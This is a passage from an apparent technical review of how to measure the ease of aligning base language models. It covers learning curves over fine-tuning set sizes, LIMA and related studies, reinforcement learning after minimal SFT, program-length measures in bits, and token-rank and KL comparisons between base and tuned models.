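Each reading also depends on a choice the experimenter makes. If the threshold is raised to 78%, arm B needs about 3,200 examples and arm A about 6,300, so B's tenfold advantage falls to twofold. If the area is computed on a linear axis instead of a logarithmic one, the 13-point gap shrinks to 4, because nine tenths of the linear axis lies between 1,000 and 10,000 examples. The final level depends on the number of examples in the pool, and if there had been only 1,000, arm B would have finished six points ahead.

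The threshold reading is also the most sensitive to noise. Arm B gains only six points between 100 and 1,000 examples. If its curve were three points lower, it would cross 70% at about 316 examples instead of 100. A researcher who reports n_δ should therefore give a range or, better, the full curve. The score with no tuning needs a separate line because a logarithmic axis has no zero.

Which reading matters depends on how many examples a developer has. Arm B gives an 18-point gain to a developer who can write only 100 examples, but one with 10,000 good examples ready to use has no reason to prefer it.

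### LIMA's thousand examples

LIMA is the best-known result about small fine-tuning sets, although its main experiment tests only one training-set size. Zhou and colleagues tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. They took 400 examples from Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from an existing instruction dataset. They wrote the other 200 themselves in a uniform, helpful tone, including 13 with toxic or malicious prompts that the responses partly or fully declined.

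Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of five other models on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of comparisons, Claude's in 46%, Google Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also did better than a LLaMA model of the same size tuned on the 52,000 examples of the Alpaca dataset. The researchers read 50 of LIMA's answers themselves and judged that half were excellent and six failed to meet the requirements of the prompt.

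These are strong results for 1,000 examples in 2023, but they don't show that the curve had flattened, because the comparison with Alpaca changed the quality of the data along with the quantity. The evidence for flattening comes from a separate ablation on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. Zhou and colleagues tuned the model on filtered Stack Exchange answers, repeatedly doubling the sample until it was 16 times its original size. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of the replies from 1 to 6, and the grade did not improve as the sample grew.

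That plateau supports only a narrow conclusion. The ablation used at least 2,000 examples for the smaller model because this made tuning more stable, so it leaves out the part of the curve where a base model becomes an assistant. A single language model graded the responses for helpfulness on a six-point scale. Every added example also came from Stack Exchange, and adding more of these answers would reach a plateau sooner than adding new kinds of request.

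Two other ablations show how much the contents of a set matter. At 2,000 examples each, filtered Stack Exchange answers gave better results than wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions, and filtering for quality and style raised the score by half a point on the six-point scale. When the team added 30 multi-turn conversations to the original 1,000 examples, the share of excellent replies in ten live conversations rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to one in 46. Those 30 conversations helped more than thousands of additional Stack Exchange answers had in the other test, though the two tests measured different things.

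The horizontal axis of the curve shows the number of examples, which is an imperfect measure of the amount of training data because examples vary in length. LIMA's wikiHow responses average about 1,800 tokens, while those from the instruction dataset average about 90. This is one reason to count bits instead. Two curves are comparable only if they use the same pool of examples.

### Where the curve keeps rising

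Raghavendra and colleagues replaced the chat grader with benchmarks that have right answers or checkable requirements. They tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on grade-school maths problems (GSM8K), questions that require several linked facts (SubQA), programming, and instruction following. The sizes were 0, 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, or as many of these as each dataset allowed. They report that accuracy P follows a power law in the number of examples D:

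P ∝ D^(1/b).

Under such a law, multiplying the data by a fixed factor multiplies accuracy by a fixed factor. If b were 4, ten times as much data would multiply accuracy by 10^(1/4), or about 1.8, whether the researcher went from 100 examples to 1,000 or from 1,000 to 10,000. The law therefore implies no threshold number of examples at which a model becomes "aligned" for maths.

The law can only describe a limited range of dataset sizes, because accuracy cannot pass 100% and the formula gives zero accuracy with zero examples, which is not how base models behave. Each curve has at most five or six sizes, so formulas that eventually level off would probably fit about as well. It is safer to conclude that accuracy was still rising at the largest size tested, which is enough to contradict the strong version of the superficial alignment hypothesis, in which scores stop improving after a little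 tuning. The rise was steadier for maths, linking facts and programming than for instruction following.

For each task, the learning curves of different base models didn't cross, so the choice of threshold would not have changed which model came first, at least in these experiments.

To find out what the extra examples improved, Raghavendra and colleagues collected Llama-3-8B's wrong answers before tuning and after tuning on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. They had GPT-4o label each wrong answer for errors of format, reasoning and, in maths, calculation. Most of the improvement in format came within the first 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. The total number of mistakes also correlated more closely with reasoning errors (r² of 0.98 for maths and 0.99 for linked facts) than with format errors (0.93 and 0.83). These correlations add little, because they seem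 to rest on four levels of training and most of the wrong answers contained reasoning errors anyway. The separate error counts are more convincing, and suggest that a single score can hide the difference between a component that saturates early and one that doesn't.

The team also tuned one copy of Llama-3-8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 maths problems. On the GSM8K test, the LIMA copy solved 14.7% of problems and the maths copy solved 46.5%. When GPT-4o compared the same answers using LIMA's judging prompt, it chose the LIMA copy's answer 84.4% of the time and the maths copy's 0.24% of the time. On SubQA, the specialised copy did better on both measures. Some of the accuracy gap in maths may come from layout, since the LIMA data doesn't teach a model to end with a marked final answer. Even so, a researcher who plotted the GSM8K results by GPT-4o's choices would pick a different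 set of 1,000 examples from one who plotted them by accuracy.

Accuracy can rise without tuning adding new knowledge. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote questions about 100 news events that took place after the base model's knowledge cutoff. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly. After tuning on a version of SubQA that contained nothing about these events, it answered 32% correctly. Tuning made the model better at using information that was already in its weights or that it could infer.

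### Tuning without instructions

Hewitt and colleagues removed parts of the training data that seem essential. In what they call response tuning, they kept LIMA's responses but replaced each instruction with an empty string, so the model could learn what good responses look like but not which response goes with which request. They also tuned models on a single narrow task, such as writing poems from titles. A judge model then compared each tuned model's responses with those of the same base model tuned on LIMA in the ordinary way, so a 50% win rate would mean equal quality.

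| Tuning data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA responses without instructions | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Maths word problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model tuned only on poems will write a recipe in ordinary prose when someone asks for one. Hewitt and colleagues explain the response-tuning result by an ability the base models already had. They gave each model an instruction with two good responses, one written for that instruction and one for another. The untuned Llama gave the matching response the higher probability 80.4% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the tuned one. The base model can therefore match answers to requests, but it gives all such answers a lower probability than other kinds of text. Raising the probability of good responses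 in general is enough to make the model produce the matching one. This explanation fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that prompts containing answers without questions gave almost the full benefit.

Part of the effect did not require any training. The team wrote three rules by hand and multiplied the resulting probabilities by those of the base model. The rules gradually raised the probability of ending the text, penalised repetition, and changed the probabilities of 15 words by fixed amounts. Llama-2-7B with these rules won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as after tuning on maths or poems. This result would sit at zero examples on a sample-efficiency curve, although someone had to work out which rules and words to use.

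Hewitt and colleagues note that these results would be less surprising if the models had already trained on instruction data, which nobody outside Meta can rule out for Llama 2. They therefore repeated the experiments on the February 2024 version of OLMo-7B, whose developers had not intentionally included instruction-tuning data, and reached similar conclusions. This is good evidence that deliberately added instruction data isn't necessary for these results, though ordinary question-and-answer pages may still have helped.

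The steep early part of the learning curve may therefore have little to do with what the examples teach. A hundred varied requests with good replies can raise a score mainly by getting the model to stop continuing the user's text and to finish its answer. A researcher can check this by plotting a second curve for training with the instructions blanked out. The gap between the two curves at each training-set size is the part of the score that depends on pairing requests with replies. Training on chess is also a useful control, because it shows that putting text in a chat template and updating the weights achieves almost nothing by itself.

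### Eight examples before reinforcement learning

Developers often follow SFT with reinforcement learning, so a score after SFT may not predict the finished model. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) tested how little SFT is enough before reinforcement learning. They used OLMo-2-1B, a small base model, and the GSM8K maths problems. Their smallest training sets had 8 to 256 "form-only" examples, each showing a sum such as 26 + 760, one line of working and a marked answer. The sums are right in one version and wrong in the other, so the wrong version can teach layout but not arithmetic.

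The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on all 7,473 training problems using GRPO. This method samples several answers to each problem from the model, rewards the correct ones, and makes answers that score above the group's average more likely. The researchers counted a test problem as solved if at least one of two sampled answers was correct.

| Before reinforcement learning | Solved afterwards |
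|---|---|
| No SFT | 35.00% |
| SFT on the full set of correct GSM8K solutions | 60.71% |
| SFT on 8 form-only examples with correct sums | 60.93% |
| SFT on 8 form-only examples with wrong sums | 69.30% |

The eight-point difference between the last two rows probably comes more from how much results vary with eight examples than from the sums, since there is no obvious reason why wrong sums should teach a model more than right ones. Form-only training also beat full SFT with the larger sets, whether the sums were right or wrong, so that finding doesn't depend on one run. Misra and colleagues suggest that a lot of detailed SFT commits the model to particular solution strategies and leaves it less room to explore.

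They also corrupted the GSM8K solutions in 360 different ways and found almost no correlation (−0.06 to 0.00) between a model's accuracy after SFT and its accuracy after reinforcement learning. But after reinforcement learning, even the worst of these models scored within 1.83 points of the one trained on uncorrupted solutions. Because the final scores hardly varied, the SFT scores had little variation to predict. The result therefore shows that models can recover from bad SFT data, not that SFT scores are poor predictors in general.

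Besides the eight examples, adaptation used thousands of problems with known answers for reinforcement learning. The grader also required an exact answer format, so the model without SFT may have lost marks, and rewards during training, for formatting as well as for wrong answers. With 32 attempts per problem, this model solved 80.1%, and every other starting point was less than ten percentage points ahead. These results come from one 1-billion-parameter model and one dataset, but they suggest that arm B's advantage at 100 examples may not persist in the finished assistant, since a few formatting examples followed by reinforcement learning might remove it.

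### When longer pretraining lowers the curve

How a base model responds to fine-tuning can also depend on how long it was pretrained. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took checkpoints from different stages of OLMo-1B's pretraining and tuned each on standard assistant datasets, choosing the learning rate separately for each checkpoint. Without tuning, the model kept improving with more pretraining. But after tuning on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with human preferences, the checkpoint from 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the one from 2.3 trillion. It also did worse on general benchmarks, scoring about the same as a checkpoint pretrained on half as much text.

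Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining and attribute it to models becoming more sensitive to changes in their weights. To test this, they pretrained much smaller models from scratch and added random noise to the weights. The longer a model had been pretrained, the more the same amount of noise damaged its predictions. Early in pretraining, the base model improves faster than this damage grows, so the noisy model improves too. Later, the damage grows faster and the noisy model gets worse. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern.

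Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in OLMo-7B, which was trained on the same total number of tokens as OLMo-1B and so saw far fewer per parameter. A billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens has seen about 3,000 tokens per parameter, while an influential estimate recommends about 20 for the best use of computing power. The OLMo-1B checkpoints also came from a single pretraining run, so they differ in learning rate, which fell over time, as well as in the amount of text. The experiments with small models removed the learning-rate difference.

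A later result suggests that the way researchers tune is partly to blame. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, tuned OLMo-1B checkpoints from different pretraining budgets but made the change from pretraining to tuning gradual. If J_s is the loss on pretraining text and J_t the loss on the assistant data, they minimised

J_α = (1 − α) J_s + α J_t, with α = min(k/τ, 1) at step k.

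The model starts on pretraining text and shifts over τ steps to assistant data alone. The team also tried constant replay, which mixes in a fixed share of pretraining text throughout fine-tuning. They ran three seeds, tried three learning rates, and reported results for both the rate with the best AlpacaEval score and the rate that best preserved general abilities.

Ordinary fine-tuning reproduced the decline. With smoothing, performance held steady or rose with longer pretraining, and the best result on one of the two datasets, Tulu-v1, came from the final checkpoint. Constant replay also helped. How hard a checkpoint is to fine-tune therefore depends on the tuning method, and Springer and colleagues' title is too general if read as a claim about the checkpoint alone. The new evidence covers only the small OLMo model, and Patil and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs the pretraining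 data, or some substitute for it, and extra compute at the start.

An experiment that compares arms can avoid much of this trouble by giving them equal amounts of pretraining. But if each arm replays its own pretraining data during tuning, arm B receives extra instruction examples that the count on the horizontal axis leaves out. Replaying the same natural text to both arms avoids this.

### Predicting the result without tuning

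Measuring a full learning curve for every candidate model takes a lot of compute, so it would help if measurements on the base model predicted the outcome. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, made 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model by continuing its pretraining for 100 billion tokens with different objectives, data mixtures and filters. They fine-tuned each variant on commonsense reasoning and on answering questions, both from retrieved documents and from memory. Across all 1,225 pairs of variants, they measured how often each pretraining indicator correctly predicted which variant would do better after fine-tuning.

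| Indicator before tuning | Commonsense | Retrieved documents | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on filling gaps in text | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Few-shot score, commonsense | 57% | 57% | 53% |
| Few-shot score, retrieved documents | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Few-shot score, from memory | 44% | 45% | 47% |

When Zeng and colleagues compared pairs of model variants, the variant that predicted the next token better usually did worse after tuning. Part of the reason may be that some variants had trained on filling gaps instead of continuing text, which would hurt their next-token predictions without making them worse at these tasks. Few-shot scores on the target task were also unreliable, and the best predictor of commonsense results after tuning was an indicator from outside that task. A classifier trained on all five indicators still got about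 a quarter of the pairs wrong, compared with half for guessing.

This seems to conflict with Raghavendra and colleagues' finding that better base models stay better. The results probably differ because Llama 2 and Llama 3 are far apart, while Zeng and colleagues compared variants of one model. Zeng and colleagues also found that their predictions improved when the true gap was larger. Matched arms in a pretraining experiment are much more like the variants, so a lower pretraining loss or a better few-shot score cannot replace fine-tuning them, though the tasks tested are narrower than acting as an assistant.

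### Giving every model the same preparation

Models also differ in how much they have already been trained on the kind of task being tested. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) use "training on the test task" to mean using knowledge of the evaluation tasks in training. An example is adding multiple-choice questions to pretraining because popular benchmarks use them. They distinguish this from leaking the test questions and don't regard it as misconduct.

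Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues correct for this by fine-tuning every model on the same task data before comparing them. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and professional subjects, newer models had seemed more accurate than older ones for the same amount of pretraining computation. After the correction, the researchers found that old and new models followed the same trend, and accuracy began to rise at much smaller model sizes. The ability had seemed to appear suddenly in large models largely because small models lacked practice with the task.

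The follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025), extended this to 24 benchmarks and 61 models. When the models were tested as released, their rankings differed even across benchmarks meant to measure similar skills. After all the models received the same tuning for each benchmark, the rankings largely agreed, and Zhang and colleagues report near-perfect agreement within model families. The table of scores also became close to rank one, meaning that each score is roughly the product of one number for the model and one for the benchmark. They recommend tuning before testing as a default part of benchmarking, but testing models as released to judge whether they are ready to deploy.

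The choice of training data can greatly affect the correction. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, tuned one small maths model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark varied by over 16%. They propose a version of the correction that needs no training set. Reinforcement learning on one labelled example teaches the task format, and then the model practises on the benchmark questions themselves, with rewards for matching its own majority answer. Changing the labelled example moved the result by less than 1%. The model never sees the answers to the benchmark questions, and accuracy was nearly the same on a half of the questions that the researchers had held back.

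With this method, Wang and Heckel compared a 7-billion-parameter maths model with versions that other teams had tuned for reasoning. In the published scores, the tuned versions gained about 27% in accuracy on average. After every model had the same practice, the gap almost vanished, except that models trained on the outputs of a much stronger reasoning model stayed ahead. In the study by Raghavendra and colleagues, maths accuracy kept rising after format errors levelled off by 100 examples. Familiarity with a task may include more than its format, so some of those later gains could be the model learning to use skills it already had. The exception in Wang and Heckel's results suggests that good enough tuning data can also add something new. Their method relies on majority voting, which works only where answers can match exactly, so it would not transfer to open-ended conversation.

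The correction is useful for measuring ease of alignment, but it also removes part of what the researcher is looking for. It compares models at the far end of the curve, after all of them have trained on many examples. In the invented example, it would rate the two arms equal at 80% and would not show that arm B reached 70% with a tenth of the examples, which is the saving a sample-efficiency curve is meant to measure. If arm B's lead had survived at 10,000 examples, extra training on the task would have been a poor explanation for it, and the researcher would have reason to think that the instruction data had improved the model itself.

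## Measuring the cost of adaptation in bits

URIAL uses about a thousand prompt tokens, and LIMA uses a thousand training examples. A third approach keeps the model's own weights fixed and trains an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights. The adapter's size is usually given as a number of weights. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compare these quantities by converting them all into bits. They treat each method as a way of writing a program that runs the model, and then measure the program's length.

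### The shortest program that reaches a score

The score of a program P on a task T is the average grade that the scorer gives its answers. The task complexity of T at performance δ is

C(T_δ) = min { len(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }.

In words, it is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ. Suppose the task is grade-school maths word problems and δ is 90%. A self-contained program would have to handle both English and arithmetic, so it would presumably be very long. It could be much shorter if it had free access to the weights θ of a pretrained model. The conditional task complexity is

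C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score(P_θ) ≥ δ },

where P_θ is the program P with access to those weights. A model is (b, δ)-adaptable to a task if C(T_δ | θ) ≤ b, meaning that some program of at most b bits gets a score of δ out of it.

The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that a pretrained model is (b, δ)-adaptable to many useful tasks with a high C(T_δ), for a relatively small b and a relatively high δ. The difference C(T_δ) − C(T_δ | θ) is the information the model contains about the task. It cannot be much larger than the model itself, because a programmer could always copy the weights into the program. Vergara-Browne and colleagues don't measure this difference, since they would need the shortest program that solves the task without a language model. They therefore assume, plausibly but without demonstrating it, that these tasks are complex without a model.

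The definition adapts Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. No algorithm can compute either quantity in general, but any working program gives an upper bound. If someone writes a 5,000-bit program that scores 70%, C(T_70% | θ) is at most 5,000 bits.

### Turning prompts, examples and weights into bits

Each program is a Python script, plus a file of data or weights if the method needs one. Software libraries count as part of the machine, so they don't add to the program's length. Using another programming language would change every complexity by at most a fixed amount, though this amount could matter for the shortest programs.

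Text goes into the program in compressed form. Arithmetic coding uses the model's own predictions to compress a text w₁, …, w_T to about

−Σₜ log₂ p_θ(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) bits.

A token that the model assigns a probability of one half takes one bit to encode, and a token with a probability of one in a thousand takes about ten. The program contains only the compressed text and uses the model to recover the original.

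| Method | What the program stores | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt (plain examples or URIAL) | A few examples, plus an explanation of the task for URIAL | Compressed length |
| Subset training | 8 to 32,768 training examples | Compressed length |
| Adapter (LoRA or Bayesian-LoRA) | The trained extra weights | 16 bits per weight, or a precision learned in training for Bayesian-LoRA |
| Full model | All the weights after tuning | 16 bits per weight |

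In subset training, the program decompresses a batch of examples, trains the model on it, and uses the updated model to decompress the next batch. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to each of the model's large weight matrices, and only the thin matrices need to be stored.

The length covers only the finished program. If an adapter is trained on 395,000 maths examples, only its weights count toward the length. A prompt adds the same number of bits whether it took a hundred benchmark runs to find or somebody wrote it at the first attempt. The length therefore measures how much information has to be added to a model, which can be small even when finding it takes a lot of work.

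The researchers ran each method with a range of settings. A program is on the Pareto curve if no other program does at least as well on both length and score. The curve shows the best score the researchers found at each length.

### What a few kilobytes achieved

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, and the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3. They used the last checkpoint from each model's first training stage, before midtraining. The millions of instruction documents in Olmo 3's midtraining mixture therefore can't explain these results, although the earlier web text may also contain some assistant-style data.

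The tasks were maths problems (GSM8K), English-to-French translation (FLORES-200) and instruction-following that a program can check (IFEval). BLEU scores a translation by its overlap with a reference translation.

With no adaptation, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes) raised Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. A program about 275 times as long, at about 1.2 million bits or the size of one ImageNet image, reached 78.4%. In translation, 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.63 to 34.43 BLEU. Instruction following needed longer programs, and all three models scored best with programs slightly longer than 10 million bits (1.25 megabytes).

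Python code makes up most of the length of the shortest programs. The script that runs a model with a prompt takes 3,704 bits, not counting the prompt, and the script that runs an unadapted model takes 2,952. If the 4,358-bit program uses a prompt, as its length suggests, the compressed prompt takes up about 654 bits, or 82 bytes. That is too little to teach a model arithmetic, so Olmo3-32B could probably solve most of these problems already and needed to be shown what kind of answer to give. A comparison of two base models should subtract the script, which is the same for both.

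Prompts scored best among the shortest programs, subset training among medium-length ones, and adapters among the longest, with some variation between models and tasks. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that research on prompts, small datasets and small weight changes describes different parts of the same curve, and that the three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis are compatible.

### Before and after post-training

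The same method can show what pretraining and post-training each contribute. With randomly initialised weights, Olmo3-7B scored at most 1.1% on GSM8K, whatever the program. After pretraining, its best score was 67.6%. On IFEval, the best score rose from 26.6% to 68.5%. The random model probably reached 26.6% because a program can satisfy some of IFEval's rules, such as a ban on commas, without understanding the request.

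Pretrained models needed fairly long programs to reach their best scores. Olmo3-7B needed 5 million bits for maths and 25 million for instruction following. For the post-trained versions of the same models, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits had little effect. Post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3's rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on maths and from 49.6% to 70.5% on instruction following. Vergara-Browne and colleagues conclude that pretraining makes strong performance possible and that post-training lets a very short program reach it.

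They acknowledge that post-training for both model families included the training data for GSM8K and IFEval, which could explain part of the effect. They added translation and e-SNLI (judging whether one sentence follows from another, with explanations) to check this, but the figures above all come from GSM8K and IFEval. The conditional measure also leaves out all the information supplied by post-training, because that information is now in θ. The Olmo 3 team used 45 billion tokens in post-training, or about 180 gigabytes of text.

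### How much shorter the programs could be

The measured lengths are upper bounds, and some are probably far too high. SmolLM3's maths score kept improving until 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, about the size of its 3 billion weights at 16 bits each. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the compressed maths dataset at only 3 × 10⁷ bits. A program that stored the dataset and training settings and repeated the fine-tuning could in principle be over a thousand times shorter. They make a similar argument against researchers who compressed fine-tuning updates to one bit per weight and took this as a sign of how little fine-tuning adds.

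Counting 16 bits for each adapter weight may also overestimate how much information the adapter can store. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found that an adapter on a 1.5-billion-parameter model can store about 2 bits of random text per weight. This is a lower bound on the adapter's capacity, so the overestimate may be less than eightfold.

A better search can also change which method wins. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, developed an adapter called TinyLoRA that changes a weight matrix W to

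W′ = W + UΣ(Σᵢ vᵢPᵢ)Vᵀ.

The matrices U, Σ and V come from W, and the Pᵢ are fixed random matrices that a program could regenerate from a seed. Training changes only the numbers vᵢ, which many layers can share. For comparison, the smallest ordinary LoRA for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million weights, or 48 million bits.

Reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 76% to 91% on GSM8K by training only 13 numbers, which take up 208 bits. SFT with the same 13 numbers reached only 83%. Morris and colleagues suggest that SFT makes an adapter use its capacity on every detail of the example answers, while a right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per attempt, all of it about the task. The size of the gain is uncertain because another table in the same paper lists the untrained model at 88.2% and the trained one at 91.8%.

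Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was already a tuned model, so its 208 bits should be grouped with the results for post-trained models. That result is also evidence only about maths. But *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between pretrained and fine-tuned models. Vergara-Browne and colleagues may therefore have found adapters only among the longest programs because the adapters they tried were relatively large. With a tiny adapter, the script would be longer than the weights, and the whole program could be about as short as a prompt.

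Vergara-Browne and colleagues tried to improve their curve by combining methods. They stored a small set of examples and trained a few extra numbers that controlled how strongly each batch's update affected each layer. In extensive experiments, the combination did no better than the separate methods. They say it remains unclear whether this means the curve is close to the true minimum or only that this idea didn't work.

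### The reply to critics

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* found that scores keep rising with more training examples, and concluded that the hypothesis is incomplete. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that their definition includes the target δ because some tasks may need arbitrarily large amounts of information for a very high score, while a good score can still require little. On GSM8K, none of their larger programs improved substantially on Olmo3-32B's 78.4%, so reaching saturation may take considerably more information. They also reply to *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, which counted as superficial only what tuning a model's output layer could achieve. On their curve, that method's programs were neither short nor accurate.

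The reply to the first criticism is correct but incomplete. The formal hypothesis is very hard to refute because it leaves b, δ and the number of tasks open. Vergara-Browne and colleagues compare the megabytes needed for adaptation with the terabytes of text used in pretraining. Almost any adaptation looks small by that standard, including fine-tuning on the whole maths dataset, which compresses to about 4 megabytes. The curves are more useful for comparing two models at the same δ, because that comparison doesn't require a definition of "small".

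### Why familiar text costs fewer bits

Program length is harder to interpret when comparing two base models if only one was pretrained on assistant-style data. That model may need fewer examples to reach δ, which is a real difference in ease of alignment. But it also predicts the words of each example better, so the same examples compress to fewer bits, and its program would be shorter even if it needed exactly as many examples as the other model. These effects are inferred from how the measure works, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues did not test them.

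Suppose both arms reach the same score after tuning on the same 100 examples, each with a 200-token reply. These numbers are invented, and the token count includes only the replies.

| | Arm A (no added assistant text) | Arm B (added assistant text) |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per token as tuning proceeds | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Bits for all 20,000 tokens | 30,000 | 24,000 |
| Bits per token on new replies after tuning | 1.2 | 1.15 |
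| Bits for 20,000 new tokens | 24,000 | 23,000 |

Arm B's program is 6,000 bits shorter. This is correct by the definition, because less information has to be added to arm B's weights. But a developer would have to write 100 examples for either arm, so the shorter program wouldn't reduce their work. The difference in length also depends on the style of the examples. If arm B was pretrained on polished chatbot answers, the difference would be larger for examples in that style than for plain ones.

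Adapters avoid this problem because a stored weight takes 16 bits however well the model predicts the training text. But familiar data still gives a model an advantage. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Llama models to do equally well on maths. They suggest that Qwen may have seen similar examples in pretraining, though the models also differ in architecture.

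Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose another measure in bits that helps to separate what a model learns from what it merely has to store. If ℓ is the number of bits needed to encode a reply yᵢ to a prompt xᵢ, the excess description length is

EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*), with i running from 1 to n.

The first term is the total number of bits needed to encode the training replies, each with the model as it was just before training on that reply. The second is the number of bits the finished model θ* would need, on average, to encode n new replies. If the replies were random coin flips, each would take one bit before and after training, so the excess would be zero, although a program that stored the examples would still need a bit for every flip. In the invented example, the excess is 6,000 bits for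 arm A and 1,000 for arm B, so arm A had more to learn from the examples. Most of the length of both programs comes from wording that even the tuned models can't predict.

A small excess is ambiguous without the final score, because a model that learns nothing also has an excess of zero. Donoway and colleagues stress that the result depends on the training algorithm, so both arms need to use the same one. They advise scoring only the answer tokens when studying a capability, so that quick gains in format don't obscure it. A researcher studying how easily a model becomes an assistant would have reason to include the format tokens, since learning the format is part of becoming an assistant.

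Their framework distinguishes eliciting a capability the model already has from teaching it a new one. Asked for 2 + 2, a model might answer "4" or "a simple addition problem", and a single example can show it which kind of answer to give. *Bits That Count*, an empirical study using the same measure, reports that in many cases a few bits in a single example can bring a model to a large share of its maximum performance if it already has the capability.

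When comparing two matched arms, the simplest safeguard is to report the number of examples alongside the number of bits. A researcher can also compress both arms' examples with the same outside model. This no longer measures conditional task complexity, but any remaining difference in compressed length then comes from which examples each arm needed and how many, not from how well each arm already predicted them.

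## Comparing next-token predictions before and after tuning

A researcher can see what tuning changed by computing the token probabilities used in arithmetic coding for the same text with both the base model and its tuned version. Measuring this token-distribution shift requires no judge model or answer key. It also provides the most direct evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis, because it compares the models' predictions themselves.

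### Ranking the tuned model's tokens

Lin and colleagues introduced the usual procedure in the same paper as URIAL, their three-example prompt. They give a query q to the tuned model, which writes an answer o₁, …, o_T by greedy decoding, choosing its most probable token at each step. For each position t, they then give the base model the query and the answer so far, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁, and sort its candidates for the next token by probability. The position of oₜ in that list is its base rank, η.

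| Base rank | Category | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| η = 1 | Unshifted | Both models put the same token first |
| η = 2 or 3 | Marginal | The base model could still easily sample the token |
| η > 3 | Shifted | The base model would be unlikely to choose the token |

Suppose a tuned model writes "You can certainly check the frame for cracks first." Counting the full stop, and treating each word as one token, this makes ten tokens. Here are some invented base ranks:

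| Token | You | can | certainly | check | the | frame | for | cracks | first | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rank | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

Seven of the ten tokens are unshifted (70%), one is marginal (10%) and two are shifted (20%). The base model has to predict the second token as a continuation of "You", even though it might have opened with a different word, because it doesn't generate its own text in this test.

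### Measuring how far the probabilities moved

A rank doesn't change if tuning makes the base model's favourite token much more probable. The KL divergence, which Askell and colleagues minimised in context distillation, does register this:

D_KL(P_tuned ‖ P_base) = Σᵥ P_tuned(v) ln [ P_tuned(v) / P_base(v) ],

where v runs over every token in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

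Take a position with only two possible tokens. The tuned model gives them probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10, and the base model gives them 0.51 and 0.49. The divergence is

0.90 ln(0.90/0.51) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.49) ≈ 0.51 − 0.16 = 0.35 nats.

The position counts as unshifted, and under greedy decoding both models write the same token. But under ordinary sampling, the base model picks the other token 49% of the time and the tuned model only 10%. Over ten such positions in a row, the tuned model picks the top token at all ten about 35% of the time and the base model about 0.1% of the time, yet the rank categories would count every position as unshifted. Zhao and colleagues' tests of decoding settings suggest that such changes matter in practice.

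Ranks can also exaggerate the difference between the models. If the tuned model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49 and the base model gives them 0.49 and 0.51, the position counts as marginal, but the divergence is less than 0.001 nats. A study that reports both measures avoids these problems. It should also state the direction of the KL divergence, because swapping the two models in the first example gives 0.49 nats instead of 0.35.

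### What shifted in Llama 2 and Mistral

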